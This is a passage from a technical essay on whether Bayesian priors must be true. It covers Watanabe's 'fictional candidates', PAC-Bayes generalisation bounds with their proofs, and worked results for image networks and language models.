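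Someone still has to choose the family of priors. In *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, a workshop talk, Fortuin (2026) argues that simplicity is always relative to a prior or a way of representing models, and that no common measure exists for comparing, say, neural networks with Gaussian processes. Measuring complexity by the length of a compressed message does not avoid the problem, because the sender and receiver have to agree on a code beforehand, and in the Bayesian version the code is the prior.

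A prior tuned only on training data can still fail on test data, which weakens the charge of circularity. If it succeeds, that is evidence that the prior suits the source of the data. But it can succeed only if some prior in the family suits the source, and the tuning does not explain why one does. Engineers had already chosen the usual settings for ordinary networks by their results on held-out data. Nobody recorded how many alternatives they discarded, so we cannot use the calculation for 1,000 combinations to work out how much of a modern architecture's success is due to that search.

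## Guarantees that do not assume the prior is true

Some defenders of Bayesian methods accept that a modeller who keeps whichever prior scores best is not reporting a belief about the world. They answer this objection by dropping the claim that the prior is true. They treat the prior as a tool for making predictions and ask how good those predictions are on data from an unknown source.

### Watanabe's fictional candidates

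Watanabe assumes that a modeller knows their model and prior are both wrong. He calls the model and prior "fictional candidates" and judges them against an unknown source $q(x)$, where $x$ now stands for a whole example, including its label. He thinks a Bayesian cannot consistently deny that such a source exists. A modeller who combines a prior with independent draws from a model treats the order of the examples as irrelevant. By Bruno de Finetti's theorem, this amounts to assuming that the examples are independent draws from some unknown distribution $q$, itself drawn from an unknown distribution over sources. The modeller's own model and prior are one special case of this assumption.

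The generalisation loss of a candidate pair after $n$ examples is

$$G_n=-\int q(x)\log p(x\mid D)\,dx$$

where $p(x\mid D)$ is the predictive distribution. This is the average log loss on new data. The prior affects the predictions but has no part in scoring them. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and has shown six heads in eight tosses. A uniform prior on the chance of heads leads to a predicted probability of 0.70 and a loss of 0.611 nats, the lowest possible. A prior with the weight of 50 earlier heads and 50 earlier tails leads to a prediction of 0.52 and a loss of 0.679. Nobody has to believe either prior to make this comparison.

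Watanabe's formula for the average excess loss, $\lambda/n$, can hold even when the prior is far from the truth. In one of his experiments, the model represented an 8 × 8 matrix as a product of two smaller ones, under a prior that made typical entries of the product run into the hundreds. The true matrix had two entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. With $\lambda = 24$ and $n = 200$ examples, the formula predicts an average excess loss of 0.12, and the average over 200 trials was 0.117.

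These are averages over training sets, and the estimate from a particular training set can be misleading. Watanabe proves that the excess generalisation loss and the excess loss estimated by leave-one-out cross-validation add up to about $2\lambda/n$, or 0.24 in this experiment. If an unlucky training set raises the true excess to 0.15, cross-validation will estimate it at about 0.09. Someone who wants assurance about the network they trained needs a bound that holds for nearly every training set.

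### A bound that holds for every prior

PAC-Bayes bounds provide such a limit. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, use a simple version that David McAllester published in 1998. Choose probabilities $P(f)$ for a list of functions before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, every function that fits all $n$ labels has a generalisation error of at most

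$$\epsilon(f)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}$$

Here the error is the share of new examples that the function labels wrongly. The proof is short:

1. A function with error $\epsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\epsilon}$.
2. If its error exceeds the bound, this probability is less than $\delta P(f)$.
3. The probabilities $P(f)$ add up to 1, so the chance that any function at all breaks its bound is at most $\delta$.

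The proof assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that $P$ was fixed before anyone saw them. It does not assume that the true function was drawn from $P$, or even that $P$ gives it a high probability.

The size of the bound does depend on the prior. For the Boolean functions of seven inputs, with 64 randomly drawn training examples and 95 per cent confidence, a uniform prior makes $\ln(1/P(f))$ equal to 88.7 for every function. The bound is then 1.43, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Mingard and colleagues point out that a uniform prior gives the textbook bound for a finite class of functions. Under the prior measured from random ReLU networks, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent, and if it fits the labels, its error is at most 12 per cent. For a function that turns up once in ten billion draws, the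 bound is 41 per cent. Two people with different priors can therefore get different bounds without contradicting each other, because both bounds are correct.

The general version covers learners that make training errors and learners that return a distribution over weights. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give the standard form. In the report's notation, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every distribution $Q$ at once:

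$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat\epsilon_Q\,\|\,\epsilon_Q\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln 2n}{n-1}$$

- $P$ is the prior, fixed before the data.
- $Q$ is any distribution over weights or functions, including one chosen after seeing the data. It need not be a Bayesian posterior.
- $\hat\epsilon_Q$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the average training error and average generalisation error of draws from $Q$.
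- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the divergence of $Q$ from the prior, the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over draws from $Q$.
- $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures the gap between two error rates.

The proof again starts with weights fixed in advance. For any such weights, training error stays close to generalisation error, and the average of $e^{(n-1)\,\mathrm{kl}}$ over training sets is at most $2n$. Because $P$ does not depend on the training set, the same limit holds after averaging over the prior. That prior average can therefore exceed $2n/\delta$ on at most a share $\delta$ of training sets. To get from $P$ to $Q$, the proof uses the inequality

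$$\mathbb E_Q[g]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_P[e^g]$$

which holds for any quantity $g$. Setting $g=(n-1)\,\mathrm{kl}$ gives the bound.

The second step fails if the prior is chosen after seeing the data. Someone could then put all the prior probability on the network that training produced, making the divergence zero. For a network that had memorised 50,000 random labels, the formula would give an upper bound on the error of less than 0.03 per cent, even though the true error rate is no better than guessing.

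### How large the added term is

Since $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge 2(a-b)^2$, the bound also implies

$$\epsilon_Q\le\hat\epsilon_Q+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln 2n}{2(n-1)}}$$

With $n=50{,}000$ and 95 per cent confidence, the two logarithms add up to only 14.5 nats, so the divergence decides everything:

| Divergence of posterior from prior (nats) | Term added to the training error | Limit on the error if the training error is zero |
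|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The last column uses the original inequality, which is tighter. All three rows are valid guarantees, but for a two-class problem, the one in the last row is worse than guessing.

The modeller doesn't have to justify the noise level or temperature. Because the bound holds for every $Q$ at once, anyone may try several temperatures and keep the posterior with the smallest bound, without paying for the search. Cooling the likelihood lowers the average training loss and raises the divergence. Zhang points out that many PAC-Bayes bounds, used as training objectives, amount to choosing the $Q$ that minimises

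$$\mathbb E_Q[\text{total training loss}]+T\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$$

Here the temperature $T$ sets how much fit a unit of divergence is worth, and makes no claim about label noise.

Trying several priors loosens the guarantee only slightly. Picking the best of 1,000 prior widths adds a penalty of 6.9 nats, the same as for the mixture prior over 1,000 settings. At a divergence of 5,000 nats, this raises the added term by about 0.0002.

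### From marginal likelihood to low error

Under a 0–1 likelihood, the posterior probability of a function that fits the training labels is $P(f)/P(D)$, so the divergence is exactly $\ln(1/P(D))$. High marginal likelihood and small divergence are then the same thing. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version for two-class problems with noise-free labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, and at least $1-\gamma$ over draws from the posterior, the drawn function satisfies

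$$-\ln\big(1-\epsilon(f)\big)<\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(D)}+\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{n-1}$$

With 10,000 labels and $\delta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.05, the limit is 50 per cent if the log marginal likelihood is −6,931, the value for random guessing, and 9.7 per cent if it is −1,000.

Valle-Pérez and Louis compared this bound with measured test error in more than 1,000 experiments, covering 19 architectures and five image datasets reduced to two classes. They used the distribution of initial weights as the prior and approximated the marginal likelihood with the infinite-width Gaussian process. The bound rose as they randomised more of the labels, and for large enough training sets it usually ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. It also predicted the effect of some design choices, correctly ranking three ways of combining neighbouring outputs in a convolutional network in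 a test on 1,000 images of handwritten characters. Among modern architectures trained on 15,000 images, the bound and the error were clearly correlated, but the differences between architectures were too small to tell whether the remaining mismatches came from the theory or the approximations.

The bound also reproduced the rate at which error falls with more data. It is higher than the true error because the log marginal likelihood includes early errors, so dividing it by $n$ gives roughly the average error so far. If the error falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, that average exceeds the current error by a factor of about $1/(1-\alpha)$, under a condition on how much the error varies. With $\alpha=0.5$, the bound settles at about twice the true error.

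This is an impressive record for a formula that uses no test data, but the bound as calculated does not reflect the choice of optimiser or the width of the network. The theorem also covers only draws from the exact posterior, so applying it to networks trained by SGD relies on the evidence that these networks resemble such draws.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that some PAC-Bayes bounds improve whenever the marginal likelihood rises, but they argue that the tightest bounds in deep learning have only limited connections to marginal likelihood and to generalisation. Someone who optimises a bound can choose a $Q$ very unlike the Bayesian posterior.

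Zhang, Reid and colleagues tested how well the prior probability of the single function found by training, $P(f)$, predicts test error. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, $\log P(f)$ was a more reliable predictor than measures of flatness, which describe how slowly the loss rises around the trained weights. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its flatness arbitrarily without changing the function or, therefore, its prior probability. The researchers also report that the simple bound is smallest on average when $P$ matches how often the learner produces each function. The best prior for a bound therefore describes how the learner behaves on the source, rather than the source itself.

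### Priors for large networks

A bound stated in terms of weights becomes useless for a large network. Suppose each of the 1,649,402 weights in the CIFAR-10 network from the opening experiment has a standard Gaussian prior, and the posterior only halves each standard deviation. The divergence is then 0.32 nats per weight, or about 525,000 nats in total, and the added term for 50,000 images is 2.3. Much of this divergence has no effect on predictions, because many weight settings compute the same function. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence between distributions over functions never exceeds the divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights.

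Learning the prior from part of the data and applying the bound to the rest can shrink the divergence, but the final guarantee is then based only on the remaining examples. Recursive PAC-Bayes, a method in Zhang's thesis, recovers some of the lost information. It splits the new posterior's error into a fraction of the old posterior's error, which already has a bound, and the excess over that fraction. The fresh examples are then needed only to bound the excess.

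For language models, researchers mostly use compression. They fix a code in advance, and each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability. The term $\ln(1/P)$ is then the size of the compressed model, at 0.69 nats per bit. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion weights. It considers models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. At 3 bits per weight, the term comes to about 0.1 nats per training token, whatever the size of the model.

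In the worked example from Finzi and colleagues, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats higher. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The model therefore gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7 on average, compared with 1 in 45 under the guarantee and 1 in 50,000 for guessing. The gap between training loss and guarantee should narrow for larger models, because their loss varies less from token to token and rounding their weights to a few bits harms their performance less. But the guarantee covers only new tokens in contexts that occurred in training. Finzi and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for whole new documents required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged its performance.

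Among these language-model results, the bound comes closest to the measurement in a study of fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, by rewarding answers that a program could confirm as correct. Their prior penalises only the length of the description of the change to the original model. With 456,285 training questions and their settings, a change that takes 5,000 bits to describe lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and one that takes a million bits lowers it by 98.

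They therefore trained a large teacher without restriction, then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy, but still above the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model with LoRA, a popular method that adjusts far more numbers, gave no useful guarantee.

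This result depends heavily on the original model, which is effectively the centre of the prior. The bound shows that fine-tuning did more than memorise the questions, but it does not explain why the original model was so easy to adapt. The prior must also be independent of the training questions, so the proof would not apply as it stands if the original model had already been trained on some of them.

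Authors usually call a bound "non-vacuous" if it beats guessing, which can be a low standard. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports an upper bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2 Small. Guessing gives a loss of 15.62, and the measured loss is 7.37. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound is 13.60, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

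The choice of prior matters even for a short prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that uninformative priors can make bounds vacuous when examples are few. Suppose someone picks a 20-token prompt using 100 examples. If the prior is uniform over 100,000 tokens at each position, the simplest bound adds 1.08 to the error. If the prior is a language model that gives each chosen token a probability of 1 in 20, the bound adds 0.56.

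*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that existing bounds often apply to networks with random weights or to compressed networks, and may not hold for the network that training produced. For example, an informative bound for LLaMA2 applies to a version rounded to 2 bits per weight.

### Whether a bound explains anything

A PAC-Bayes guarantee does not require the prior to be true. Unlike a model-relative justification, it assumes only one thing about the source, which is that training and test examples are independent draws from it. But the size of the bound still depends on the prior, because the bound grows with the divergence between the posterior and the prior. A critic can fairly say that we now have to explain why this divergence is small instead of why the prior suits the data.

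A small bound is also not enough to explain generalisation. If a network is tested on 10,000 held-out images, a standard inequality shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that its true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error. This bound is tighter than almost any PAC-Bayes bound and requires no prior, but it does not show why the network's error is low.

Defenders can answer that the divergence provides information that a test score does not. If the prior is fixed in advance, the divergence can be calculated from the training data alone, and it measures a property of the network and the data together. Mingard and colleagues interpret $P(D)$ as the probability that a network with random weights fits every training label, and so as a measure of the network's bias towards those data. When the labels are random, this probability is tiny and the bound rightly gives no useful guarantee.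 The theorem then relates the measured bias to error on examples not used to measure it.

This answers the objection that the argument is circular well, because good test results are no longer the only evidence that the prior suits the source. The answer works best for the image experiments, where the prior came from the initial weights. In the fine-tuning experiments, a small divergence shows that a short description of the change was enough, but this applies to the compressed student, not the teacher.

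Although a small bound is evidence that the prior suits the data, a large bound is not evidence that the prior is unsuitable. For example, the weight-based calculation for the CIFAR-10 network could not rule out an error of 100 per cent, but the network misclassified about 14 per cent of its test images.
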